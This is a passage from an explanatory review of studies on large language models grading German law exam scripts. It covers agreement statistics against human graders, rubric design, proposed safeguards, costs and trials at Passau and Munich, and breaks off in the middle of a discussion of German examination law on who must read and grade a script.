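Both of the best versions still favoured the middle of the scale. Compared with the average human grades, DeepWrite with GPT-4o overrated all five failing scripts and underrated the five best. KlausurenKIste with Gemini overrated every script below 7 points. Favouring the middle keeps the average error small, but it gives students who are likely to fail too little warning.

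### Twenty-seven models and four prompts

Al Zubaer and colleagues published the most thorough German study in May 2026. They combined the 71 criminal-law papers from Passau with the 16 scripts from Munich and had 27 models grade all of them. Each model worked with four different prompts:

- a minimal prompt, with only the case, the student's solution, the grading range and the output format
- grading instructions and a rubric
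- grading instructions and the sample solution
- grading instructions, the rubric and the sample solution

Every model graded every script three times with each prompt, for a total of about 28,000 grades. The table shows the average QWK for a selection of models, first for criminal law, then for public law.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .31 / .58 | .56 / .85 | .39 / .79 | .60 / .91 |
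| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .16 / .57 | .48 / .86 | .43 / .68 | .57 / .88 |
| GPT-5.2 | .31 / .36 | .30 / .69 | .47 / .62 | .43 / .87 |
| GPT-5.1 | .18 / .60 | .15 / .40 | .15 / .47 | .09 / .36 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | .01 / .15 | .31 / .60 | .23 / .45 | .45 / .79 |
| Mistral Large 3 | .07 / .11 | .27 / .71 | .21 / .42 | .35 / .79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .00 / .01 | .07 / .18 | .03 / .12 | .06 / .17 |

When the models had the rubric and the sample solution, GPT-5 had the highest agreement in both subjects. In public law, its agreement of .91 equalled the average between Heidebach and the human assistants who used the rubric. Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, which universities could run on their own computers, came fairly close in public law but not in criminal law.

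Grading accuracy also depends on how a system uses the model. On the same 16 scripts, Al Zubaer and colleagues calculated a QWK of .76 for the best Gemini 2.5 Pro version in the Munich trial. The same model reached .88 when it received the whole script in one prompt with the rubric and the sample solution. Splitting a script into parts may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, though the prompts also differed in other ways.

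### Why a rubric can help more than a sample solution

GPT-5 graded better with the rubric alone than with the sample solution alone, especially in criminal law (.56 against .39), even though a sample solution contains much more law. The solution to the criminal-law case even included notes on how graders should treat particular mistakes. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the structure of the information matters more than its detail.

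A sample solution shows what a very good answer contains, but not what each part is worth or how much a student may leave out and still pass. In Anna's case, it might contain half a page on custody and half a page on her intention. A grader could not tell from this whether a student who handles only custody well deserves a 3 or a 7. With a rubric and a conversion table, the model only has to judge whether each element is present and how good it is.

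In public law, the rubric may also have helped because Heidebach used it to produce the reference grades, so a model given the same rubric was following the same procedure. This cannot explain why GPT-5 did better with the rubric than with the sample solution in criminal law, where a legal expert wrote the rubric long after the research assistants had graded the papers.

The rubric's advantage is less general than the averages suggest. Of the 27 models, 16 graded better with the rubric than with the sample solution in criminal law, and 15 did in public law. Many of the others were so close to chance with either that the comparison means little, but some were not. GPT-5.2, for example, did clearly better with the sample solution in criminal law, and adding the rubric lowered its agreement slightly. A university should therefore test its chosen model with its own rubric before relying on this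 finding.

### Why GPT-5.1 got worse

GPT-5.1's agreement with the human grades, measured by QWK, fell as it received more information, from .18 to .09 in criminal law and from .60 to .36 in public law. Al Zubaer and colleagues do not explain this, but their correlations for criminal law may help explain it. With both the rubric and the sample solution, GPT-5.1's grades had a Pearson correlation of .31 with the human grades but a QWK of only .09. For GPT-5, both figures were .60.

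Only QWK penalises differences in severity and spread, so the gap between .31 and .09 shows that GPT-5.1 used the scale very differently from the human graders. The gap could arise, for example, if the model's grades were half as spread out as theirs and, on average, between five and six points lower or higher. The published results do not show whether the model graded more harshly or more leniently.

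GPT-5.1's ranking of the scripts also got worse, so a wrong grading level is not the whole explanation. With the rubric alone, its correlation was still .45. The researchers ran every model with its provider's default settings, so GPT-5.1 may have reasoned less than GPT-5 before answering, but they did not test this.

GPT-5.2 had a milder form of the same problem. Its correlation of .59 was almost equal to GPT-5's, so it ranked the papers about as well, but its QWK was only .43. GPT-5.2 might grade nearly as well as GPT-5 if its grades were adjusted using a few human grades, but the same adjustment would help GPT-5.1 much less.

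### Combining three models

Al Zubaer and colleagues also tested whether several open models together grade better than the best of them alone. They formed one group of three large models and one of three smaller ones, and used either the median or the lowest of each group's three grades. The table shows the better of these two rules for each group, with the rubric and sample solution in the prompt.

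| Grader | Criminal law (QWK) | Public law (QWK) |
|---|---|---|
| Three large open models, median | .47 | .88 |
| Best of the three alone | .45 | .79 |
| Three smaller open models, lowest grade | .49 | .83 |
| Best of the three alone | .34 | .79 |
| GPT-5 alone | .60 | .91 |

The biggest gain, .15, was for the smaller models in criminal law. Taking the lowest grade probably helped because these models tended to be too generous. Averaging out random errors cannot be the main reason, because the median should do this better, yet it reached only .37. Taking the lowest grade is thus a crude correction for leniency, and it could make grading worse with models that are already strict.

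With the minimal prompt, which does not describe what the answer should contain, combining three models worked little better than using one. The gains in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the models and identified the better rule on the same scripts they used to measure the result.

### How far off the individual grades are

The individual grades are less impressive than a QWK of .91 suggests. This table shows how often each grader matched or missed the reference grade when it had the rubric and the sample solution.

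| Grader | 2 or more points too low | 1 too low | Exact | 1 too high | 2 or more too high | 2 or more off in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Criminal law* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 13% | 12% | 17% | 28% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 13% | 15% | 12% | 39% | 61% |
| Large open models, median | 16% | 9% | 9% | 13% | 54% | 70% |
| Smaller open models, lowest | 30% | 11% | 14% | 11% | 34% | 64% |
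| *Public law* | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 4% | 29% | 33% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 8% | 40% | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Large open models, median | 21% | 2% | 17% | 35% | 25% | 46% |
| Smaller open models, lowest | 38% | 10% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 58% |

In criminal law, GPT-5 matched the reference grade on one script in eight and was at least two points off on more than half. It graded too high about as often as too low, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not help. In public law, 60 per cent of its grades were too high and 10 per cent were too low.

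Such errors are compatible with a QWK of .91 because the Munich scripts vary so widely in quality, from 1 to 15 points. If GPT-5's grades had about the same average and spread as Heidebach's, a QWK of .91 corresponds to a typical error (the square root of the average squared gap) of about 1.6 points. The same calculation gives 3.2 points for the criminal-law papers. Giving every criminal-law paper the average grade would have produced a typical error of 3.5 points, which is hardly worse, but it would not have distinguished good papers from bad ones, as GPT-5 does to some extent.

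Graders with the same QWK can also perform differently. In public law, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the median of the three large open models both have a QWK of .88, but Gemini gives the exact grade more than twice as often.

### Two very different sets of scripts

The public-law result is uncertain because it rests on 16 scripts, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. If QWK behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, the 95 per cent interval around .91 runs from about .76 to .97. Random grades for these scripts had an average QWK close to zero but a standard deviation of .37, so the middling scores of weaker models in public law may be partly luck. For criminal law, with 71 papers, the interval around .60 runs from about .43 to .73. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two sets seems real.

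It would be wrong to conclude that criminal law is harder to grade than public law, because the sets differ in almost everything else too:

| | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| Format | take-home paper, written over weeks with all sources | timed mock examination with statutes only |
| Average length | 6,573 words | 1,481 words |
| Reference grades from | research assistants | the instructor who set the case |
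| Author of the rubric | a legal expert, after the grading | the same instructor, before the grading |
| Known agreement among human graders | none | .91 |

Al Zubaer and colleagues think the open-ended format explains part of the gap, since students with weeks of time write longer and more varied solutions. Unreliable reference grades may explain as much of it. Nobody graded the criminal-law papers twice for the study, so the reliability of their grades is unknown. If they were as reliable as those of a single BenGER reviewer (.63), even a flawless grader would reach a correlation of only about .79 with them. GPT-5's .60 would then be considerably closer to the maximum possible, though still well below it.

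The state examination resembles the public-law set in format, but the high agreement on that set depends on a rubric written by the same person who supplied the reference grades. State examiners usually grade cases that someone else wrote. To find out how well GPT-5 agrees with them, researchers would need scripts that several experienced examiners have graded independently.

### Final examinations in the United States

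An American study with more scripts supports the finding about rubrics. Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four law school final examinations, according to Nagl. With the professor's rubric, the model's grades had correlations of .78 to .93 with the professor's. Without it, the correlations were .66 to .80. The most detailed rubric produced the highest agreement. Agreement did not improve further when the model scored each element of the rubric separately or compared scripts in pairs.

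These correlations don't measure how strictly a model grades. Strictness matters less in the United States, where many law schools grade on a curve and the order of the scripts largely decides the grades. A German examiner must decide whether a script deserves a 3 or a 4 regardless of how the other candidates did. In criminal law, GPT-5.2 was reasonably good at ordering scripts but much worse at deciding what grade each one deserved.

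For one question, a professor graded the answers a second time. The two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, although the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers looked at the scripts on which GPT-5 and the professor disagreed most, they found errors by both.

### One hundred and forty civil-law scripts in Passau

The largest German trial took place in Passau on 27 June 2026. In a practice paper in civil law, 145 of 166 students agreed to have three AI systems grade their scripts in addition to the usual human grader, according to Universität Passau's *FAQ zur KI-Korrektur*. The systems were DeepWrite, KlausurenKIste and one from the university's institute for legal didactics. The faculty published the results for 140 scripts in Universität Passau's *Statistiken zur KI-Korrektur im Klausurenkurs*. The last four columns below are calculated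 from its figures.

| Grader | Average grade | Failed | Average distance from human grade | 2 or more points off | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 6.21 | 23% | | | | |
| DeepWrite | 5.66 | 21% | 1.57 | 47% | .73 | .69 |
| KlausurenKIste | 6.38 | 17% | 1.80 | 49% | .64 | .63 |
| Institute for legal didactics | 7.00 | 9% | 1.89 | 46% | .67 | .64 |

The faculty describes KlausurenKIste as closest to the human graders, which is true of the average grade, but DeepWrite was closer on individual scripts. KlausurenKIste graded some scripts too strictly and others too generously, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average, whereas DeepWrite was somewhat too strict overall. The institute's system failed only 13 students, compared with 32 for the human graders, so some failing students who read only its feedback would have thought they had passed.

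All three trials included KlausurenKIste and DeepWrite. The next table compares the two systems' average errors with the average error from giving every script the same grade, whichever grade fits best. The Munich figures are for the best version of each system and measure the distance from Heidebach's grades.

| Trial | Scripts | KlausurenKIste | DeepWrite | Same grade for every script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
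| Bielefeld, December 2024 | 14 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.14 |
| Munich, June 2025 | 16 | 1.69 | 2.06 | 3.19 |
| Passau, June 2026 | 140 | 1.80 | 1.57 | 2.39 |

Between Munich and Passau, both systems went from being worse than giving every script the same grade to being clearly better. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the Passau scripts were closer together in quality, which makes small errors easier to achieve, and because the researchers did not select the best of several versions afterwards in Passau.

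In Passau, six human graders each marked a different batch of scripts, and some of the AI systems' apparent errors were actually the human graders' mistakes. A professor regraded the scripts on which the human and AI grades differed most, and the document describes four of them.

| Human grader | DeepWrite | KlausurenKIste | Institute | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 to 10 |
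| 9 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 to 6 |

In all four cases, the professor's grade was closer to the middle of the three AI grades than to the human grader's. On the second script, the human grader had awarded raw points for problems the student had not discussed. On the third, the grader had overlooked correct points in very long paragraphs.

These four scripts don't show that the systems are generally more accurate than people. The faculty chose them because the gaps were large, and in each, all three systems disagreed with the human grader in the same direction. A human mistake is especially likely in such cases. The document also doesn't mention whether the professor knew the earlier grades. A fairer test would have the professor grade a random sample of scripts without seeing any other grade. It would also show how often the human grader and the systems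 make the same mistake, which nobody notices when their grades agree.

Even so, the regrading is a reason to be cautious about the QWK values of .63 to .69, because even a perfect grader would have disagreed with the person who gave a 9 to a script worth 3. Agreement was much higher in Munich, where the person who wrote the rubric set the reference grades, and in the American study, where the professor who taught the course set them. The quality of the reference grades may explain much of the difference in agreement between these studies.

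### Speed and cost

AI systems are faster and cheaper than human graders. Strecker and colleagues estimate that a person needs between 15 minutes and two hours to grade a paper, depending on its length and how carefully they work, while the systems need seconds or minutes. In Passau, the faculty recorded the times of two human graders, who averaged about 14 and 27 minutes per script. The faculty pays 12.80 euros per script, or about 128,000 euros a year for roughly 10,000 practice scripts.

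Each of the three systems cost about 500 euros for the Passau trial, or roughly 3.45 euros per script. Running a model alone costs far less. Al Zubaer and colleagues paid an average of less than three US cents per grade for the models whose costs they report, which do not include OpenAI's. Development costs more. DeepWrite received almost 2 million euros in public funding over four years, although only part of it went into grading law papers.

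None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check the results. Judging by the Passau trial, if nobody checks, nearly half of the grades will be two or more points away from what a human grader would have given. If someone has to read every script, most of the saving disappears. For its practice papers, Universität Passau plans to have people review only the scripts that the system flags as difficult to assess. This works only if the flagged scripts include the ones the system has graded wrongly. None of these trials measured how often a model gives a wrong grade without any sign of difficulty.

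## Rubrics and safeguards for a model grader

Al Zubaer and colleagues found that a rubric helped GPT-5 more than a sample solution did. However, a grader that follows a flawed rubric repeats the flaw on every script. In a review from October 2026, Nagl explains how to write a rubric for a German law case and proposes seven safeguards for the model that applies it. Each safeguard has some support from research in law or other subjects, but nobody has yet tested all seven together.

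### Dividing up the points

The person who sets the case distributes a fixed number of raw points, such as 100 or 180, over the headings in the sample solution's outline. Strecker and colleagues explain that a setter can assign every point individually or give, say, ten points to a whole passage. A table then converts the total into grade points. Some setters instead give each heading a percentage of the final grade, which requires no table but means that the grade always rises linearly with the points.

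In *Prüfen im rechtswissenschaftlichen Studium* (2015), Heidebach described a binding grading sheet for take-home papers in public law at LMU Munich. In summer 2014, 14 graders used it on 427 papers. The sheet divided 100 units among the sections of the solution, with half a unit as the smallest step. Graders wrote the units they awarded beside each passage and explained any they withheld.

Colleagues objected that a legal argument does not fit into a table. Heidebach replied that graders have to weight the parts of a solution anyway, and that without a shared grading sheet each grader weights them differently. Strecker and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They think detailed rubrics work better for cases with a set order of examination, as is usual in public law, than for cases that depend on open questions of evaluation. For the second kind, they would fix only the rough weight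 of each main part.

### What earns a point

Nagl recommends giving points for arguments rather than bare results. Suppose a rubric for Anna's case awards four points for "Ben kept custody". A student who guesses this result gets all four, while one who argues well for the opposite gets none. If the rubric instead awards the points for explaining what custody requires and using the bakery and the missing lock to decide whether Ben kept it, each student's score depends on their reasoning.

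Criteria can be yes-or-no questions or scales with several points. Graders agree more closely on yes-or-no criteria, but partly because such criteria discard information. Two graders who would have given an argument two and four points out of five may both tick "yes". Splitting criteria into ever smaller items does not always help. Nagl's compromise is a few yes-or-no requirements for each legal step. A grader also needs ways to record that a step did not arise, that the answer is uncertain or that a technical check failed. If these count as "no", a student can lose points for a software error.

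A rubric can award points for method, such as structure and the appraisal style, in a separate block or within each section. Strecker and colleagues suggest giving method 15 to 25 per cent of the total. A separate block makes this weight easy to control and suits qualities that graders can judge only across the whole solution. Nagl prefers to award the points within each section, where a second grader can check them against a particular passage.

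Some German rubrics include a pool of points that graders award according to their overall impression. Nagl rejects this because nobody can check such points, and they bring back the variation that the rubric was meant to reduce. A limited version would be acceptable if graders could award no more than a tenth of the points this way, for qualities such as good priorities or a sound solution that nobody foresaw, and had to give a written reason. Even a tenth is a lot, since it is worth about three grade points in BenGER's conversion table for a script above the pass mark.

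### When one decision removes the next step

A rubric is hardest to write where one decision can make later steps unnecessary. In Nagl's example, question A is worth four points and step B six, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes.

For example, suppose the baker in Anna's case stops her after she has ridden a few metres. Question A is whether Ben still had custody of the bicycle when she got on it. Step B is whether she had gained custody by the time the baker stopped her, which distinguishes theft from attempted theft. If Ben no longer had custody, Anna could not take the bicycle from him, so B does not arise.

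The table shows invented scores for three candidates. The last two columns compare a fixed total of ten points with a total that leaves out B when the candidate does not reach it.

| Candidate | A (of 4) | B (of 6) | Out of ten | Without B if not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensibly answers no | 4 | does not arise | 40% | 100% |
| Wrongly answers no | 2 | not reached | 20% | 50% |
| Answers yes, makes a mistake in B | 4 | 2 | 60% | 60% |

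If Ben had walked home and forgotten the bicycle, both answers would be arguable, and a candidate who defensibly answered no would have done everything the task required. Marked out of ten, that candidate would still get only 40 per cent, which is a fail in BenGER's table and worse than the result of the candidate who made a mistake. If the answer were marked out of four instead, the candidate would get a perfect score for half the work, while anyone who answered yes would have to earn six more points on a difficult issue, so candidates who knew this would have a reason to answer no.

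If Ben was only in the bakery, "no" is wrong. The candidate loses points for A, but the grader should not penalise the same mistake again in later steps. The examiner decides how much the wrong answer counts, but neither a total of ten points nor a total of four allows for that. Marking out of ten means the candidate also loses all six points for B, while marking out of four gives the candidate 50 per cent, a pass, despite getting A wrong and never attempting B, the harder step.

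A candidate who answers yes and makes a mistake in B loses points for it as usual, because the mistake is a new one. Some examinations ask for an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), in which candidates continue as if they had decided an earlier point the other way. Everyone must then address B, and mistakes in it count even for those who answered no.

No formula determines the total, so the examiner needs a rule for it. One option is to assign six points to the steps that follow a "no" answer, such as examining unlawful appropriation. Under Nagl's standard, these steps should demand an equal performance but need not be equally long. The rubric also has to record why a step is missing. If a script contradicts itself and follows both paths, the grader must not simply pick the one that scores higher.

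Heidebach left it to the graders to transfer the units to the student's own structure, using subtotals for the larger sections. This is flexible, but two graders may convert the same script differently. A model grader would have the same freedom unless the examiner had written out the alternative path.

### Fatal errors and the pass mark

Some examiners consider certain mistakes so serious that a script containing one cannot pass, but they disagree about which mistakes these are. Nagl proposes that the setter define them in advance, along with their effect, such as minus points or a lower grade. Such a rule might be useful for a model grader, because GPT-4o gave high marks to Polish judgments that the examining committee would have failed. Nobody has tested whether the rule would have made GPT-4o fail them.

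Heidebach opposes special treatment for an isolated error, because failing a student who handles all but one of a paper's many problems well would be disproportionate. Heidebach adds that an error that affects the rest of the solution can also lose the student points in later sections, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the rule against penalising a mistake twice. A model grader could also wrongly detect a fatal error and fail a good script because of that single misreading, so an examiner should confirm every such finding.

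The conversion table can change more grades than any single criterion. Heidebach's graders added up the units for their papers and then recommended one of three tables, for a hard, medium or easy exam, and the chosen table applied to everyone. Choosing the table after marking protects students if the setter has underestimated the difficulty of the case, but it also makes the standard depend partly on how well the group did. Heidebach also notes that a setter can weight the sections so that the easy points alone are not enough to pass. Nagl would leave the choice of table to the examiner and have ordinary code apply it.

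### Seven safeguards

| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| A rubric that the examiner has written or reviewed | Rubrics by models are worse than those by experts, and a single sample solution leaves out defensible alternatives |
| A quotation from the script for every point awarded | Graders give credit for things the student did not write |
| Test answers with known outcomes | Nobody knows in advance how a grader will treat unusual scripts |
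| Repeated runs | The same script can get different grades on different runs |
| Calibration against independent human grades | A grader may be too strict or too generous throughout |
| Referral to the examiner | A grader can be wrong without any sign of doubt |
| Records of how each grade came about | Without them, nobody can trace or properly challenge a grade |

Experts need time to write rubrics. According to Nagl, each item in PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three hours of expert work, including its rubric. Universität Passau is therefore testing whether AI can suggest rubrics and improve sample solutions, for instance by adding other ways to solve the case. Model-generated rubrics have so far been worse than expert ones, but the models in those comparisons had no sample solution to work from. Even with one, a model would have to make assumptions about what each step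 is worth and how much to expect under exam conditions. Nagl wants every draft to mark these assumptions so that the examiner can check them. If the examiner corrects the rubric during grading, scripts already marked need regrading on the changed criteria.

Requiring a model grader to quote the passage that earns the points makes it easier to catch points awarded for something the student never wrote, as happened in Bielefeld. Ordinary code can check whether the quoted passage appears in the student's answer, but not whether the grader has interpreted it correctly, since a student may state a rule only to reject it. A failed check is the system's error, so the answer should be graded again or sent to the examiner, and the student should never lose points for it.

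In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on non-legal texts that combines a fixed rubric, checked quotations and calibration. The system turns the rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text and calibrates the resulting scores against 200 human grades. On student essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human graders (QWK) was .46 with a plain prompt and .71 with the full system. Calibrating the plain prompt's grades in the same way raised agreement only to .54.

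Hong and colleagues then removed one part at a time. Agreement on the essays was still .68 without the fixed checklist or without the quotations. It was .66 without the last step of calibration, which matches the spread of the model's grades to that of the human grades. These drops are within the margin of error, although agreement also fell in every such comparison on three other sets of texts. Every version kept the regression that weights the scores for each criterion to predict human grades, so this step may account for much of the gain.

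For a law exam, Nagl considers such a regression a change to the grading standard, which the examiner would have to approve. The regression also requires many human grades. Passau's practice course receives about 200 scripts a week, so fitting the weights to 200 human-graded scripts for each new case would leave none for the model to grade. Fitting them to 100 worked almost as well on the essays, but in Passau humans would still have to grade half of the week's scripts.

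### Testing the grader before and during use

Before a model grades real scripts, Nagl would give it answers whose outcome is known. An empty answer and a copy of the facts should score close to zero, and the sample solution should score high. Nagl would then test variants of one real script. Padding should not raise the score, a paraphrase should leave it unchanged, and removing a decisive reason should lower it by the points for that reason. If a variant changes an early decision and adapts the rest of the script to it, the score should change only as far as the examiner's rule allows. BenGER's prompt has rules for such cases, but nobody has yet tested a grader of legal answers on them. Text placed in an answer can also mislead model graders, and passing a test for this shows only that a grader withstands the known methods.

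Repeated runs show how much a grade depends on chance. Nagl proposes grading a sample of scripts several times, with each version of the rubric and with two different models, to see how much each contributes to the variation. Stable grades can still be wrong, because a faulty rubric produces the same error every time. Comparing different systems has a similar limit, because it does not reveal mistakes they share. According to Universität Passau, the three AI systems in its trial differed from one another by four points or more in only seven cases, but from the human grader by five points or more in 16. Some of those 16 differences were due to the human grader's mistakes.

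For calibration, people grade a sample of scripts independently and without seeing the model's grades. The final test has to use other scripts, and other cases too if it is meant to show that the grader will work in future exams. It also has to be repeated whenever the model changes. Nagl cites an audit by Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli in which updates shifted models' severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale, which would be more than two grade points on the German scale.

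### Would examiners notice a wrong proposal?

Under Nagl's scheme, the model only proposes a grade, and the examiner decides. Some scripts carry a warning however confident the model is, including those that take an unforeseen path, contradict themselves, fail a quotation check or fall close to the pass mark. Universität Passau also plans to pick out scripts that differ strongly from the sample solution or from other students' work, which are likely to include any good but unusual solutions. Referring work to people can use up much of the time a model saves. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, Gerd Kortemeyer and colleagues had to refer about 70 per cent of the items to people to match human accuracy.

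Warnings do not help when a script looks ordinary and gets a plausible but wrong grade. The examiner would have to notice the error without a warning, and nobody has tested whether examiners do. Since second examiners tend to follow the first grade when they know it, Nagl recommends that examiners form their own view before they look at the model's proposal.

An experiment could settle much of this. Some examiners would grade scripts without a model's help, and others would grade the same scripts with a model's proposed grades. The researchers would set a few of these proposals several points too high or too low. If the second group's grades moved towards the false proposals, human review would offer less protection than it appears to.

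Good records would provide evidence from everyday use. Nagl wants them to include the versions of the rubric and the model, the prompts, the quotations, the original proposal and every change the examiner made, with the reason. They would show how often examiners overrule the model, although a low rate could mean either that the model grades well or that examiners have stopped checking.

### Comparing answers in pairs

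Graders can also work without a rubric by choosing the better of two answers, and a statistical model then turns many such choices into a ranking. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this method with rubrics. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 tasks from commercial legal practice at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers then judged the answers, using a rubric for some tasks and comparing pairs for others.

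| | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers pooled | .91 | .15 |
| Individual comparisons in the intended order (chance is 50%) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single grader. Each task had about 17 judgements per pair of levels. If every lawyer is right 66.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 93 per cent of the time, so pooling turns a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking.

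Length also played a large part. The better answer was almost always the longer one, so Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones. In 300 repeated comparisons, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues assume that length helps an answer in one case as much as it hurts in the other:

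before = 50 + *Q* + *L*  and  after = 50 + *Q* − *L*

*L* is the effect of length and *Q* the effect of everything else, both in percentage points. Solving the equations gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so about 66 per cent of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. Without the length effect, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57 per cent of the time, not far above the rubric's 54.2 per cent across all pairs. Longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased.

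The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the task. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, answers of different quality got the same points. The prompts varied depth, precision and nuance throughout the answer, but Nagl points out that real scripts also differ in which issues they treat, and that rubrics capture this. Yang and colleagues say lawyers may recognise some qualities that they cannot list in advance, but their data cannot distinguish this explanation from weak rubrics.

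All eight models that Yang and colleagues tested also put more answers in the intended order when comparing them in pairs than when using rubrics. But GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the lawyers' at only .38 with pairs and .20 with rubrics, so neither method made the model a dependable substitute for the lawyers.

Nagl's main objection to ranking examination scripts is that a ranking contains no pass mark, so the best of ten failing scripts would still come first. A bare preference for one script over another also gives candidates no reasons to learn from or challenge. Graders could compare each script with a few others whose grades are known and explain their judgment on each criterion, but nobody has tested this.

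### What a rubric may leave out

Persuasiveness and good judgement are hard to describe in advance. Two students can earn the same rubric points for discussing Ben's custody and using the facts, even if one argues much more convincingly. Heidebach avoided very small units for the main problems so that graders could take the level of argument into account. Nagl's limited allowance for overall quality has the same purpose. Both give graders back some of the discretion that causes them to disagree. No study has yet shown how much discretion a rubric for law exams should leave.

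Students may also learn to satisfy the rubric without getting better at law. Nagl compares this to prompts that developers tune to one grader's preferences. Research outside law has found that using rubrics improves students' performance, but it is unclear whether law students would gain skill or only higher scores. Setting new cases helps somewhat, because students cannot memorise the points for a case they have not seen. It helps less against habits that earn method points in every case, such as writing out all four steps of the appraisal style where one sentence would do.

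### Which uses the evidence supports

Nagl develops rubric graders and acknowledges that this may have influenced the review, but its conclusions about their use are cautious. The evidence is strongest for feedback on practice papers, where a wrong grade has no official consequences. Such a grade can still mislead a student who is about to fail, so Nagl wants the feedback to state how uncertain it is.

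According to Nagl, the best-supported design for benchmarks that compare AI models is a model grader that uses expert rubrics and is checked against legal experts. BenGER only partly fits this design because it uses the same ten criteria for every case.

A model could also serve as a second reader in exams that count. The examiner would grade first, to avoid being drawn towards the model's grade, and a large gap between the two grades would lead to another look at the script. Such gaps have exposed human errors in Passau and in the American study. Nagl calls this arrangement plausible but barely tested.

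No study has validated a model that grades such exams without an examiner. Universität Passau goes further than Nagl and rules out AI grading for every exam that counts, now and in the long term.

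## What examination law, data protection law and the EU AI Act allow

Current German law requires an examiner to read every script in a state examination and decide its grade, so a model cannot grade a script alone. Whether a model may propose a grade or check one afterwards is less clear, because the courts developed their rules in disputes about human examiners. EU law adds requirements for personal data, automated decisions and AI systems.

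### What a candidate can challenge in court

Article 12 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, protects the free choice of an occupation. Someone who fails a state examination on the last permitted attempt loses access to the legal professions, so courts hold the examination to constitutional standards. The Federal Constitutional Court issued the leading decision on 17 April 1991 (1 BvR 419/81).

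Examiners have a margin of judgement (*Bewertungsspielraum*) when they weigh the parts of a solution, assess how persuasive it is and choose a grade. According to Nagl, courts check whether the examiner read the script completely and correctly, applied the same standards to all candidates, and avoided contradictions and irrelevant considerations. Courts do not regrade the script, because a judge has not seen the other scripts and would hold one candidate to a different standard from everyone else.

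Courts review in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. Candidates have answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*), so an examiner must accept a solution if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. For example, a student makes no mistake by arguing well that Anna does not commit theft if she plans to leave the bicycle at the station, even though this contradicts the sample solution. But answer latitude does not guarantee a particular grade, and the student may still earn fewer points than someone who argues the same view better.

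If the examiner complains that the student overlooked an issue, however, a court mainly checks whether the examiner interpreted the task in a comprehensible way, because deciding which issues a task requires is part of the examiner's margin of judgement. Simmerlein (2018), a Bavarian state attorney, explains this in a note on a decision by the Federal Administrative Court (6 B 71.17).

The rule against penalising a mistake twice also comes from the courts. Nagl cites one decision that forbids a second deduction for a follow-on error, and another that lets the examiner decide how much such an error still counts. A model that graded every answer strictly against the sample solution could violate both this rule and the candidate's latitude to give a different but defensible answer, and courts would not defer to it on whether an answer was defensible.

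### Each examiner's own standard

Examiners set their own standards for a task and must apply them to every script they grade. In *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019, case number 6 C 19.18), the Federal Administrative Court (*Bundesverwaltungsgericht*, BVerwG) describes these standards as a frame of reference based mainly on the examiner's own experience, assessments and ideas. The law does not require two examiners to share the same frame of reference, so differences in severity like those Hufeld measured are not unlawful in themselves.

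A candidate in the second state examination received 3 points from one examiner and 1 from the other, and argued that they should have followed a fixed scheme giving each part of the paper a share of the grade. The administrative court in Lüneburg rejected this argument in December 2025 (6 A 179/24, reported by Dötterl). It called the candidate's scheme no more than a starting point for discussion and held that even the sample solution does not bind examiners. In August 2026, the administrative court in Düsseldorf held that examiners need not write down what they expect or how much each part counts (15 K 555/24).

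Germany's highest tax court had taken a similar view in 2014 in a case about the tax adviser examination. According to Nagl, the court held that a point scheme is an aid that examiners may depart from, and that candidates have no right to a marginal note justifying every point.

None of these rulings forbids a rubric. The main benefit of a shared rubric is that different examiners grade more alike, but candidates cannot demand this in court. Under the rulings, examiners may also depart from a rubric, provided they treat comparable scripts alike. A model that applies the rubric mechanically cannot decide for them when to do so.

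### Reading the script

In a judgment of 9 October 2002 (6 C 7.02), the BVerwG held that examiners must acquaint themselves personally and directly with each script and evaluate it independently. *Zulässigkeit der nachvollziehenden und mittelbaren Korrektur* (2011), an article on marking at universities, distinguishes between examiners who read the script and retrace an assistant's marking and examiners who leave the marking to the assistant. The first arrangement is the closest human parallel to a model that proposes grades. According to Nagl, the 2002 judgment allows preliminary marking by an assistant only where the examination procedure provides for it.

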